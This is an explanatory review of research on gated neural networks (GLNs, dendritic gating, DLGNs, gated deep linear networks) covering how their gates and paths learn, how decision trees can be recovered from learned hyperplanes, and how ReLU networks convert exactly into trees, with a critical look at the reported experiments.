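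$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_i \frac{w_i\, \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Inputs with smaller variances have more influence on the output. If the inputs have means 2 and 5 and variances 1 and 4, the weights (1, 1) give an output mean of 2.6 and a variance of 0.8. The weights (0.5, 2), selected on the other side of a hyperplane, give a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1. The output mean always lies between the smallest and largest input means, so Budden and colleagues added constant inputs at the ends of the target range.

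This version had lower errors than three earlier neural methods on seven of nine standard regression datasets. On one of the other two, which concerns the resistance of yacht hulls, its error was 3.76, compared with 1.01 for the best method. When predicting the torques in a robot arm with seven joints, it had a mean squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the best competing system. These results required 40 and 2,000 passes through the data, so they are evidence of accuracy but not of fast learning.

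### A model of neurons

Backpropagation is a poor model of learning in the brain, partly because a neuron would need access to the strengths of its outgoing connections. Local learning avoids this problem, but real neurons don't have a table of alternative weight vectors. *A rapid and efficient learning rule for biological neural circuits* (Sezener, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues, 2021) replaces the table with dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. In the paper's dendritic gated network, each branch has one weight vector and one fixed random half-space gate, and the neuron adds up the vectors of its open branches.

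If two branches have the vectors (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the neuron uses their sum, (0.5, 1.5), when both are open. A GLN unit with two hyperplanes would learn a separate vector for each of the four contexts. A dendritic neuron with ten branches stores ten vectors, whereas a GLN unit with ten hyperplanes would need 1,024.

On ten scrambled MNIST tasks, this version also forgot the first task about half as fast as a ReLU network did, while elastic weight consolidation almost completely prevented this forgetting. The layer sizes suggest that the ten dendritic networks together had about eight times as many weights as the ReLU network. Sezener and colleagues say the numbers were about equal, but that seems to be true only of a single dendritic network.

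They propose that the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, works similarly, with small inhibitory neurons gating the dendrites of larger Purkinje cells. To test this, they imaged calcium signals, a marker of activity, in three awake mice. The activity of 72 of 142 inhibitory neurons was associated with weaker signals in the dendrites of at least one nearby Purkinje cell. In the segments where suppression was clearest, which covered about a third of the visible dendrite, signals fell by an average of 42%. These results support the idea that inhibition can act on individual branches, but they don't show that it depends on fixed random hyperplanes, and a 42% reduction is much weaker than closing a gate. *CDRL* (2026), a cerebellum-inspired model that learns from rewards, also uses fixed random hyperplanes as dendritic gates.

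### What fixed and learned gates reveal

In a GLN, each input's gate pattern is fixed before training begins. The pattern shows which side of each random hyperplane the input lies on, so it contains nothing that the network has learned. If images of the same digit have similar patterns, this shows only that the images resemble each other. The network stores what it learns in the weights that the pattern selects.

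Fixed gate patterns can still be useful for identifying where an input lies in the input space. Budden and colleagues describe an algorithm for choosing actions that uses GLN gates to estimate how often similar inputs have occurred, so that it can explore unfamiliar ones.

Sezener and colleagues trained a ReLU network, whose gates are learned, and a dendritic gated network, whose gates are fixed, on the same two tasks. The inputs were points in a square, so every gate's boundary could be plotted. After the first task, both networks classified its points perfectly. In the ReLU network, most of the boundaries had become parallel to the lines separating the two classes, so one could have inferred from the gates alone which direction mattered. The dendritic network's boundaries remained in their random initial positions.

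The second task's class boundaries were at right angles to the first task's. Many of the ReLU network's gates rotated to match the new boundaries, and its accuracy on the first task fell to 66%. The dendritic network still had 91% accuracy on the first task. The learned gates were therefore evidence mainly of what the ReLU network had learned most recently.

A GLN is in some ways easier to interpret than a network with learned gates. Every unit predicts the same label, so one can see where each layer makes mistakes. In a 2017 experiment with points arranged in spirals, a first-layer unit fitted the data poorly, a middle-layer unit made mistakes only near the center, and the top unit was almost perfect. The output of a hidden unit in a DLGN can't be interpreted as readily. One can also trace each weight vector in a GLN to the training examples that directly changed it, because those examples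 all fell in its context.

It is harder to describe what a GLN has learned overall. Each network behind the MNIST pictures has 304 hyperplanes and 1,216 weight vectors, and each image selects 76 of the vectors. The resulting map of 784 weights applies only until the image changes enough to cross a hyperplane. Because the hyperplanes are random, the places where the map changes are arbitrary and unlikely to line up with anything meaningful. In 784 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/28 in size, so the two are nearly at right angles. Training can turn a DLGN's hyperplanes towards a boundary that matters, although a person may still not recognize what they separate.

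Finding out what a GLN has learned requires comparing the weights it selects on either side of a hyperplane. If a unit's two weight vectors are equal, the hyperplane has no effect on that unit. Vectors as different as (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1) show that the unit has learned to treat the same evidence differently on the two sides, even though the hyperplane was placed at random.

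## How training distributes paths among inputs

Training that moves the gates also changes how many paths are active for each input. Lorik and colleagues studied this with a problem that is easy in one part of the input space and hard in another. The inputs are points on a circle, each labeled with a number that varies slowly around the top half and rapidly around the bottom half.

### An easy half and a hard half

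The experiment used a ReLU network with five layers of 16 units, a DLGN of the same size, and a second DLGN whose random gates stayed fixed. The overlap kernel, which counts the paths that two inputs share, was computed during training for pairs of points around the circle. After three passes through the data, the loss had only fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, but the ReLU network and the DLGN with learned gates already had far more active paths in the top half of the circle than in the bottom half. This pattern stayed roughly the same until the loss was below 0.01, after about 200 passes.

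Both networks fitted the top half within a few passes and took more than 100 to fit the bottom half. The DLGN with fixed gates needed over 2,000 passes to reach a loss of 0.01. After 8,000 passes, its output still fluctuated rapidly in the top half, where the label does not.

Drawings of the DLGN's gates show where the extra paths came from. Lorik and colleagues present four units from each layer as representative. In the last layer, three of the four were on in roughly the top half of the circle.

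A small change in the number of gates that are on can greatly change the number of active paths, because the path count is the product of the gates on in each layer. Lorik and colleagues define the DLGN without biases, so every gating line passes through the center of the circle, and a gate that is on at one point is off at the opposite point. If 12 of a layer's 16 gates are on at a point in the top half, only 4 are on at the opposite point in the bottom half. Suppose the other four layers each have 8 gates on at both points. The top point then has $12 \times 8^4 = 49{,}152$ active paths and the bottom point has 16,384. If instead every layer had 10 gates on at the top point and 6 at the bottom, the counts would be 100,000 and 7,776.

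The comparison with fixed gates shows that learning the gates helped, but not that it helped by giving more paths to the easy half. Lorik and colleagues describe the redistribution as very beneficial for learning, but later call it a weakness of gradient descent, because the easier job gets more of the paths. An experiment that forced most gates to cover the bottom half could test whether the redistribution helps or hurts, but they don't report one. The fixed network was also very narrow. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained larger networks with random gates on CIFAR-10, and these fitted their training images almost perfectly, so fixed gates don't always make fitting this slow.

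With the fixed tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, gradient descent fits slowly varying parts of the target before rapidly varying ones. This is an older explanation for why a network learns the slowly varying half first, but Lorik and colleagues argue that it can't account for their result, because the tangent kernels of their networks were still changing substantially while the gates reorganized. They hypothesize that the movement of the gates changes the kernel, which is plausible because the kernel depends on which paths two inputs share.

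### The path-allocation conjecture

Lorik and colleagues think of paths as a resource that gradient descent allocates. They conjecture that the regions where paths are active move preferentially towards parts of the input space where the target is simple. (Hyperplanes also tend to move towards places where the label jumps, as the next section describes.)

They tested the conjecture on Fashion-MNIST after altering its labels. The first five classes, from T-shirts to coats, kept one label each. They divided each of the other five classes, from sandals to ankle boots, into five clusters of images and gave the 25 clusters random labels from a set of five. Two clusters of sandals could then have different labels, and one of them could share a label with a cluster of bags. The networks had five hidden layers of 128 units. In the DLGN, the average number of active paths was consistently higher for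 images from the first five classes, which had the simple labels.

This result is confounded because the two groups differ in their images as well as their labels. A coat fills more of the frame than a sandal does, and this alone could change how many gates are on. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to scramble the labels of the T-shirts and coats instead and see whether the sandals and boots then get more paths. The circle is better evidence because its two halves have the same shape and differ only in their labels.

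The evidence is also more complete for DLGNs than for ReLU networks.

| Finding | ReLU network | DLGN |
|---|---|---|
| More paths are active on the easy half of the circle | Shown | Shown |
| The network fits the easy half first | Shown | Shown |
| Training is much slower with fixed random gates | Not tested | Shown |
| Most last-layer gates cover the easy half | Not drawn | Shown |
| Clothing images with simple labels have more active paths | Plotted in an appendix | Shown |

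Lorik and colleagues use the similarities in the first two rows to argue that a DLGN is a faithful stand-in for a ReLU network. But those similarities are only in how many paths are active and what the network outputs, so they don't establish that the ReLU network's deeper gates, whose boundaries can bend, cover the easy half the way the DLGN's gates do.

### Supplying the gates in advance

These experiments show where the gates went but don't provide equations that predict it. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, took a different approach, in which the theorist chooses the gates and then calculates how the weights learn. Their model is the gated deep linear network (GDLN). It is a graph in which each node is a group of units and each arrow is a matrix of weights. Both nodes and arrows have gates. The activity of node $v$ is

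$$h_v = g_v \sum_{q} g_q\, W_q\, h_{s(q)},$$

where $q$ runs over the arrows into $v$, $s(q)$ is the node where arrow $q$ begins, and $g_v$ and $g_q$ are the gates. There is no other non-linearity. The settings of the gates come with each training example, as part of the dataset.

A pathway in this model is a chain of whole weight matrices from input to output, so it includes many of the unit-by-unit paths discussed so far. A network can have millions of paths but only a few pathways.

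Gradient descent with a small learning rate changes the weights on arrow $e$ according to

$$\tau \frac{dW_e}{dt} = \sum_{p} W_{\text{after}}^{T} \Big[\, \Sigma^{yx}(p) - \sum_{j} W_j\, \Sigma^{x}(j,p) \Big] W_{\text{before}}^{T}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale, $p$ runs over the pathways through $e$, and $W_{\text{before}}$ and $W_{\text{after}}$ are the products of the weights before and after $e$ on the pathway. The bracket is the error that remains for the pathway to correct. Its first term, $\Sigma^{yx}(p)$, is the average product of target and input, counting only examples for which pathway $p$ is open. The second term subtracts what the network already produces. The index $j$ runs over all pathways to the same output, $W_j$ is the product of the weights along pathway $j$, and $\Sigma^{x}(j,p)$ averages the products of the inputs over examples for which both pathways are open.

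The gates affect learning only through these averages, so each pathway learns like an ordinary deep linear network with its own version of the dataset. Two pathways interfere only if some example opens both.

### Two contexts

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a small task. The input is a pair of numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In context 1 the correct answer is $x_1$, in context 2 it is $x_2$, and the two contexts are equally common.

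Suppose a single pathway is always open. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1/3, and the target equals $x_1$ only half the time, so the average product of the target and $x_1$ is 1/6. The same holds for $x_2$. The weights that minimize the squared error are therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

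For the input (0.8, −0.4), the network outputs 0.2 in both contexts, although the correct answers are 0.8 and −0.4. Its overall mean squared error is 1/6, half the error from always outputting zero.

When each context has its own pathway, the first pathway is open only in context 1, where its target is always $x_1$. Averaged over all the examples, the product of its target with $x_1$ is 1/6, the product with $x_2$ is zero, and the square of each input is 1/6. The first pathway therefore learns the weights (1, 0). The second learns (0, 1), and the network solves the task exactly.

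Part of this solution was built in, because the network receives information about the context only through its gates. If the gates opened at random, regardless of context, both pathways would learn (½, ½). But the gates don't specify which coordinate to use, so the weights had to learn that.

### Learning as a race

The equations simplify further under two assumptions. The averages for the different pathways must be compatible, meaning that one can break them all down into the same set of independent directions, and the weights must line up with those directions. Networks that start from small random weights approximately satisfy the second condition early in training. Each direction then behaves like a network with a single number passing through it. For a pathway with two weight matrices, the strength $a$ of one direction follows

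$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - d\,a),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly that direction of the input is correlated with the target and $d$ measures how much the input varies along it. The strength grows slowly from its small starting value, then speeds up and levels off at $s/d$. The time this takes is roughly proportional to $1/s$.

In the two-context task, $s$ is $\sqrt{2}/6 \approx 0.24$ for the pathway that is always open and $1/6 \approx 0.17$ for each gated one. The open pathway therefore learns the wrong answer about 1.4 times as fast as the others learn the right one. A pathway that more examples use can learn faster at first even if it can't solve the task alone.

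Saxe and colleagues call this competition a neural race and study it in a network with $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs. Each of the $M^2$ tasks is to send information from one input group to one output group. The network could use a separate hidden pathway for each task or send them all through the same hidden layer. When $P$ tasks share a hidden layer, the learning rate is proportional to $P/M^2$ for the hidden weights and $\sqrt{P}/M^2$ for the input and output weights. With $M = 10$, the hidden weights learn 100 times as fast when all tasks share a layer as when each has its own pathway, and the other weights learn 10 times as fast, given the same weights and remaining error. If both arrangements exist in one network, the shared one reduces the error before the separate pathways have learned much.

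Sharing also lets the network perform tasks it never trained on. It maps an item to the same internal representation whichever input group it arrives through, and every output group can use that representation. In simulations with $M = 10$, this worked reliably once each input group had trained with about 40% of the output groups. On versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotated or scrambled images and permuted labels, the threshold was again about 40%. (The CIFAR-10 images first passed through part of a network pretrained on the same dataset.)

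The result depends on starting from small weights. When the initial weights were large, the network learned its training tasks about as well but failed on new combinations, because it kept a different random representation for each input group. This is the regime in which a wide network acts as a kernel method.

A GDLN can reproduce the learning curve of a ReLU network if someone chooses the right gates. Saxe and colleagues did this for the XOR problem, in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. They used four pathways, each open for one of the four examples, and the loss they calculated closely matched that of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units. They acknowledge that their analysis provides no mechanism for selecting the gates.

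### Finding the gates of a ReLU network

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) look for a GDLN that gives the same output as a particular ReLU network for every training example throughout training. Such a GDLN always exists, because its gates can copy the state of every ReLU gate for every example, but this copy may be as complicated as the original network. They therefore look for a GDLN with as few distinct gate patterns as possible, so that the description is still exact but a person might understand it.

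Their first task adds a third coordinate to XOR. It is $\Delta$ for one label and $-\Delta$ for the other, so when $\Delta$ is above zero a flat plane can separate the labels. One candidate GDLN has two pathways, one for each label, and its $s$ is $\Delta/2$. The other has a pathway for each of the four examples, with

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac18 + \tfrac{\Delta^2}{16}}.$$

The two speeds are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$. In simulations, the ReLU network's loss followed whichever candidate was faster. At $\Delta = 0.5$, for example, $s$ is 0.25 for the first candidate and 0.375 for the second, so the network treats each example separately even though a plane would be simpler and would also work.

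The main task is closer to answering questions about objects. The input specifies one of eight objects and one of three contexts, and the output lists the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others only in one. Jarvis and colleagues found that a gated network with four pathways matched the ReLU network. One pathway is always open, and each of the other three is open in two contexts. No unit in the ReLU network belonged to a single context, although one might expect the network to develop a separate group of units for each.

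Such pathways can together produce an output for only one context, even though none of them is active in that context alone. Suppose an object has a property in context 1 but not in contexts 2 and 3. The pathway common to all three contexts learns the average, 1/3. The pathways shared by contexts 1 and 2 and by contexts 1 and 3 each contribute 1/3, and the pathway shared by contexts 2 and 3 contributes −2/3. The total is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 in context 1, and 1/3 + 1/3 − 2/3 = 0 in each of the other two.

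Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The network has no "context 1" unit, so someone looking for one might conclude that the network has no clear structure, even though four gate patterns describe it.

### How good is the match?

The calculated loss of the four-pathway GDLN closely follows the ReLU network's loss throughout training. Their sample outputs also agree, and maps of their hidden representations look almost identical. A GDLN with a separate pathway for each context learns more slowly and doesn't match the ReLU network.

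Jarvis and colleagues also argue that no other set of gates would fit, apart from trivial rearrangements. In one step, they show that a unit in a single hidden layer can't be on for object 2 in context 1 and object 1 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations. Let its weights be $a$ and $b$ for the objects and $c$ and $d$ for the contexts. The first two conditions require $b + c > 0$ and $a + d > 0$, so the four weights have a positive sum. The other two require $a + c \le 0$ and $b + d \le 0$, so the sum can't be positive. After ruling out further options, they simulated the two that remained and chose the one that matched, so the uniqueness claim rests partly on simulation.

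With four or five contexts, the matching GDLN again had a common pathway, plus one pathway for each context that was closed in that context and open in all the others. The output properties had the same hierarchical structure in every context, which made the equations easier to solve but also made the task more regular.

Adding a second hidden layer weakened the match. All the units in the first layer stayed on for every example, so that layer was linear, and the second layer used the same kind of gates as before. But the timing varied between runs, because the weights didn't always line up with the directions the theory assumes. Jarvis and colleagues ran each network 100 times and compared the most typical run of each. Those two runs agreed closely, and the spread between runs was similar for both networks.

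An appendix offers a preliminary method for finding the gates automatically, though the main results don't depend on it. The method records which units are on at intervals during several training runs and groups similar records with k-means clustering. With four clusters, it recovered the same four patterns on the three-context task. With three, one cluster blended two patterns. The user has to choose the number of clusters, for example by checking how much each extra one improves the match. The method also assumes that each pattern stays constant during training.

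Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is useful only if a few pathways are enough, since a GDLN with many pathways is as hard to interpret as the ReLU network. Their inputs were also unusually simple because each one directly encoded its object and context, whereas a network that classifies photographs has to extract both from pixels.

### Learned gates and supplied gates

The DLGN experiments track how gradient descent changes the gates, but no equation predicts the resulting path counts. GDLN equations predict how fast each pathway learns once the gates have been supplied. Jarvis and colleagues partly address this limitation by requiring the supplied gates to reproduce a real network's behavior, although they still choose the candidates by intuition or clustering.

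The race may help explain the uneven allocation on the circle. Suppose a path covers one whole half and contributes a constant wherever it is active. Its learning signal is then proportional to the average label on that half. If the label is $\sin\theta$ on the easy half, with $\theta$ running from 0 to 180 degrees, the average is about 0.64. If it is $\sin 9\theta$ on the hard half, the peaks and troughs nearly cancel and the average is about 0.07. A broad path would therefore have a signal nine times as strong on the easy half. This can only be part of the explanation, because the race equations keep the gates fixed and the gates on the circle moved.

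If this is right, the number of active paths is a poor guide to how difficult or important an input is. On the circle, the inputs that needed more work had fewer active paths. Units that serve several contexts also make gates harder to interpret, because the meaning of one gate can depend on which others are on.

In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024), Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues study a case between these two, in which gradient descent learns both the gates and the weights of a linear network. The output is $\sum_p c_p W_p x$, where each gate $c_p$ scales a whole weight matrix. The network trained on two tasks in alternating blocks, without being told when the task changed. If the gates could change faster than the weights and had to stay positive and bounded, each matrix specialized in one task, and the gates later switched between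 them. Without these constraints, the network overwrote its weights in every block. Sandbrink and colleagues also explain the specialization mathematically. As the matrices become more distinct, the gates switch faster, which protects each matrix from the other task. But these gates respond to recent errors rather than the current input, so the theory doesn't predict where a DLGN's hyperplanes will settle.

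## Recovering a decision tree from learned hyperplanes

Banerjee and colleagues hypothesized that training moves a DLGN's hyperplanes towards places where the correct label changes. To test this, they trained a DLGN on labels whose boundaries they had chosen. The hypothesis is easy to check in a DLGN because one can list all the gating hyperplanes and measure how far each is from a true boundary.

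The labels came from an oblique decision tree. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) defines each internal node of such a tree as a test of whether a weighted sum of the input's features, plus a constant, is positive. In an ordinary decision tree, each test uses only one feature. The result of each test sends the input down one of two branches, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each test divides the data along a hyperplane, called a split.

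### Boundaries that matter only locally

A split deep in a tree affects only the inputs that reach it, so its hyperplane is a label boundary in some places and not in others. Banerjee and colleagues measure this with the local discontinuity coefficient. For a region $R$, a boundary where $f(x) = 0$, and labels $Y$ of +1 or −1, it is

$$\gamma(R, f) = \tfrac12 \,\Big|\, E[Y \mid X \in R,\ f(X) > 0] - E[Y \mid X \in R,\ f(X) < 0] \,\Big|.$$

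This is half the difference between the average labels on the two sides of the boundary, counting only inputs in $R$. It is 1 if the boundary separates the labels perfectly within the region and 0 if the averages are equal.

Consider a tree with three splits. The root tests whether $x_1$ is positive. If it is, the label is the sign of $x_2$, and otherwise it is the sign of $x_3$. Suppose each coordinate is positive half the time, independently of the others.

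| Boundary | Region | Average label on the positive side | Average label on the negative side | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | $x_2 > 0$ and $x_3 < 0$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | everywhere | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| $x_2 = 0$ | $x_1 > 0$ | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The root has a coefficient of zero over the whole space, although crossing it changes the label for half the inputs. Crossing it changes the label from −1 to +1 in some places and from +1 to −1 in others, so the two effects cancel.

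This cancellation is a problem for greedy tree learners such as CART, which choose each split by how well it immediately separates the labels. A greedy learner would start with $x_2$ or $x_3$, because splitting on $x_1$ gains nothing on its own, and would end up needing five splits instead of three. In a deeper tree the extra splits multiply, and each one leaves less data for the splits below it.

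Banerjee and colleagues used trees with 15 splits on four levels and 16 leaves that each receive an equal share of the inputs. The hyperplanes are at right angles to one another, so knowing which side of one hyperplane an input is on gives no information about which side of the others it is on. The two leaves below each last-level split have opposite labels.

In such a tree, only the splits in the top three levels have equal numbers of both labels on each side, though the paper describes every split this way. Each last-level split decides the label for an eighth of the inputs, so its coefficient over the whole space is 1/8, not zero. A single hyperplane that averages the directions of all eight last-level splits, with matching signs, is about 69 degrees from each of them and predicts the label correctly 61.5% of the time. A classifier can therefore reach this accuracy without identifying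 any of the true splits, so 61.5% is a more useful baseline than 50%.

### Where the hyperplanes moved

The main test used 30,000 training points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions. The DLGN had four layers of 20 units and therefore 80 gating hyperplanes. To compare two hyperplanes, Banerjee and colleagues scale their weight vectors, $v$ and $z$, to length 1 and compute

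$$\min\big(\lVert v - z \rVert,\ \lVert v + z \rVert\big).$$

The distance is zero if the hyperplanes coincide and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. Before training, the closest gating hyperplane to each true split was between 1.17 and 1.28 away, an angle of roughly 70 to 80 degrees. After training, it was between 0.05 and 0.10 away, or 3 to 6 degrees. Random hyperplanes in 100 dimensions almost never come this close, so training must have moved the gating hyperplanes toward the true splits.

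The test was repeated with 100 units per layer. The table gives the number of gating hyperplanes that ended within 0.3 of a split, averaged over the splits at each level.

| Splits | 80 hyperplanes | 400 hyperplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 13 | 27 |
| Second level (2 splits) | 4 | 2.5 |
| Third level (4 splits) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Last level (8 splits) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Total within 0.3 of any split | 36 | 41 |

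Banerjee and colleagues conjecture that a label boundary attracts hyperplanes in proportion to the size of the region where it matters. One way to estimate that size is the share of inputs whose label would change if they crossed the split. This share is a half for the root, a quarter for each second-level split and an eighth for each third-level split. It is also an eighth for each last-level split, because fewer inputs reach it but crossing it always changes their label. The counts follow the same order, including the tie between the last two levels, although the root's count exceeds the others by more than these shares would predict. Each column comes from a single trained network.

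More than half of the 80 hyperplanes, and about nine-tenths of the 400, did not end up near any of the splits. The paper doesn't investigate what these hyperplanes do. Someone who didn't already know the tree couldn't tell from this list which hyperplanes were close to a real boundary.

Making the network wider also made the result worse. For four of the 15 splits, the closest of the 400 hyperplanes was still 0.38 to 0.68 away, which is 22 to 40 degrees. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the greediness of gradient descent, which pulls many gates to the same boundary and too few to others. They use the same theory to explain why pruning a large trained network often works better than training a small one from scratch. Doubling the width of $L$ layers multiplies the number of paths by $2^L$, so some path is more likely to start in a useful place. This explanation is hard to reconcile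 with the wide network's results, since it had 625 times as many paths and recovered fewer of the splits.

### From clusters to a tree

The cluster of hyperplanes around the root makes it possible to build a tree without knowing the true splits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a DLGN on the data and multiply its gating matrices together to obtain the hyperplanes.
2. Group the hyperplanes with DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where points are dense and leaves isolated points out.
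3. Use the center of the largest cluster as the split.
4. Divide the data along this split and repeat the procedure on each half with a new DLGN.

A branch ends when it has too little data or all its data have the same label, and the leaf predicts the majority label. Once the root is found, each second-level split is the root of a smaller tree, so it should attract the largest cluster in its half of the data. Recovering 15 splits takes 15 networks, but most train on small subsets, so the total computation is about four times that of training one DLGN on all the data.

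The procedure depends on a cluster forming, which doesn't always happen. In a DLGN-SF, the variant that learns each hyperplane directly instead of through a stack of matrices, each split, including the root, ended up with exactly one of the 40 hyperplanes within 0.3 of it. The network had found every split, but no cluster showed which one was the root. It was also smaller, so it isn't clear whether its size or its design prevented the cluster.

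Banerjee and colleagues compared the extracted tree with other methods on three datasets, each labeled by a tree with 15 splits. The table gives test accuracies for some of the methods. A disjunctive normal network is built to learn unions of intersections of half-spaces. A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard classifier that can be linear or use a fixed kernel.

| Method | 20 dimensions, 20,000 points | 100 dimensions, 30,000 points | 500 dimensions, 50,000 points |
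|---|---|---|---|
| DLGN | 96.1% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| Tree extracted from DLGNs | 93.1% | 88.2% | 62.5% |
| ReLU network | 90.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| Disjunctive normal network | 89.8% | 74.8% | 61.6% |
| SVM with a kernel | 76.5% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
| GLN | 66.8% | 61.3% | 59.6% |
| Linear SVM | 63.4% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| CART | 57.3% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

At 20 and 100 dimensions, the extracted tree was more accurate than the ReLU network, and the paper reports that the tree's splits closely matched the true ones. An earlier method for learning oblique trees by gradient descent reached 84.9% accuracy at 20 dimensions but fell to 64.7% at 100.

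At 500 dimensions every method failed. A single hyperplane can achieve an accuracy less than four points below the best result of 65.1%, and the extracted tree beat that baseline by only one point. The number of training points per dimension had fallen from 1,000 to 100, so a lack of data may be the cause, but the paper doesn't report a test with more data.

Some of the comparisons give the DLGN an advantage. The list of training settings to search was 12 times as long for the DLGN as for the ReLU network, whose accuracy was sensitive to its settings. The GLNs' low scores may partly reflect their size, since they had at most 50 units per layer, while the DLGNs and ReLU networks could have 1,000. But a GLN would probably have scored poorly anyway, because it can't adjust its random hyperplanes to match the tree's splits.

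### Twenty real datasets

Banerjee's group also tested the DLGN on 20 real tabular datasets, with 100 to 396,000 training rows and 7 to 2,400 features. Every task had two classes, and accuracies were averaged over five splits of the data. The DLGN was more accurate than the GLN on all 20 datasets and more accurate than the ReLU network on 18, with one tie and one loss. Compared with a random forest, which combines many ordinary decision trees, it was more accurate on nine datasets, tied on three and less accurate on eight.

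Many of these differences are smaller than one percentage point. The largest gaps between the DLGN and simpler methods were on a forest cover dataset, where the DLGN reached 94.7%, the random forest 94.2%, the ReLU network 92.9% and the linear SVM 78.3%. On electricity prices, the random forest beat the DLGN, 87.6% to 82.8%.

The results don't include the extracted tree, so there is no evidence that the procedure yields an accurate tree on real data, where the true boundaries may not be flat and no one can check the splits against a known answer. Tables of real data would also have been a good test of whether people can read the splits, because their columns have names.

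### Does accuracy force the hyperplanes into place?

The DLGN's design partly explains why its hyperplanes move towards the splits. The value network receives a constant input, so with hard gates the DLGN's output is constant between hyperplanes and can change sign only at a hyperplane. A DLGN that classifies 94% of inputs correctly must therefore have pieces of gating hyperplanes close to most of the true boundaries. The labels also came from splits along hyperplanes, which suits a network whose gates have hyperplane boundaries.

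A disjunctive normal network can represent these trees exactly, but at 100 dimensions it was almost 20 points less accurate than the DLGN, so having the right form isn't enough for high accuracy. Accuracy doesn't require 13 hyperplanes near the root, so their concentration there is better evidence for the conjecture than the fact that some hyperplane ended near every split.

Banerjee and colleagues leave proving the conjecture to future work but suggest a mechanism. A true split may be useless over the whole space and yet separate the labels well in a small enough region. If the gates in other layers happen to confine a path to such a region, gradient descent can turn the path's remaining gate towards the split. This makes the rest of the problem easier, so other gates can learn other splits. Depth matters in this account because each layer adds a restriction. A leaf of a four-level tree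 is an intersection of four half-spaces, as is the region of a path through four layers, and DLGNs with four layers worked best.

The last-level splits are the only ones with any signal over the whole space, which suggests that the gates should find them first. The experiment can't confirm this order, because the paper reports the distances only before and after training, and most of the gates that found a split ended near the top of the tree. Measuring the distances throughout training would show whether some gates find the lower splits first and so give other gates a signal for the root split.

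The extracted tree combines splits from several networks, so it doesn't show that a single DLGN contains a readable tree. The first DLGN supplies only the root, and the procedure discards its other hyperplanes. The remaining splits come from networks trained on data that earlier splits have divided. The paper also doesn't measure how often the tree and the first DLGN agree on individual inputs, so the tree is better regarded as a description of the labels than as an explanation of that network.

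### Evidence from ReLU networks

Banerjee and colleagues believe that what they learned from the DLGN applies to deep networks in general, but they measured only the DLGN's hyperplanes. A ReLU network's deeper gates have bent boundaries, so one can't use a single distance to compare them with a flat split.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, studied the boundaries of ReLU gates by placing a small shape around a data point and counting the units whose pre-activations had different signs at different corners. Each such unit has a gate boundary close to the point. In one experiment, they trained a ReLU network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. After about 10,000 steps, the boundaries began to move away from the training images. In the plane through three of the images, many of the boundaries gathered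 around the line where the network's decision changes.

A ReLU network doesn't need gates at its decision boundaries in the way a DLGN does, because it computes a linear function between gate boundaries, and that function can change sign without crossing one. The experiment therefore gives some independent support for the idea that gates move toward decision boundaries during training. Humayun and colleagues observed similar changes in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the earlier experiment by Sezener and colleagues, many gates of a small ReLU network also turned parallel to the boundaries between classes.

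But the gates on MNIST gathered around the network's own decision boundary, which need not be where the correct label changes. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes gate boundaries that are concentrated near the training examples when the training error reaches zero and move away only afterwards. A ReLU network inspected at that earlier point could therefore have most of its gates around individual examples instead of between classes.

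### Trees that are exactly equivalent to a network

Other researchers convert a network into a tree without looking for clusters. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, starts by making each first-layer gate a split. Once the states of these gates are known, the second layer's gates also have flat boundaries, so they become splits too. This continues through the layers, and each leaf holds the linear function for one activation pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has such a tree, and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm for constructing it.

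The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network, but it is usually far too large to read. A ReLU network with 80 units has a tree with up to $2^{80}$ leaves, or about $10^{24}$, while the tree that generated the labels in the main test has 16. Aytekin shrank the tree of a tiny network trained to compute $x^2$ from 16 leaves to five by removing those that no input can reach. The tree's thresholds weren't symmetric around zero, which showed that the network hadn't learned the symmetry of $x^2$.

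*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster conversion that also handles convolutional networks. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate how much each input feature matters. They also warn that the method may not scale to image tasks.

Exact conversion to a tree works equally well for a network with random weights, so the tree's existence is not evidence of what the network has learned. The exact tree's splits follow the order of the layers, even if the first-layer gates are not the most important. The tree extracted from DLGNs matches any particular network less closely, but it has about as many splits as the problem requires.

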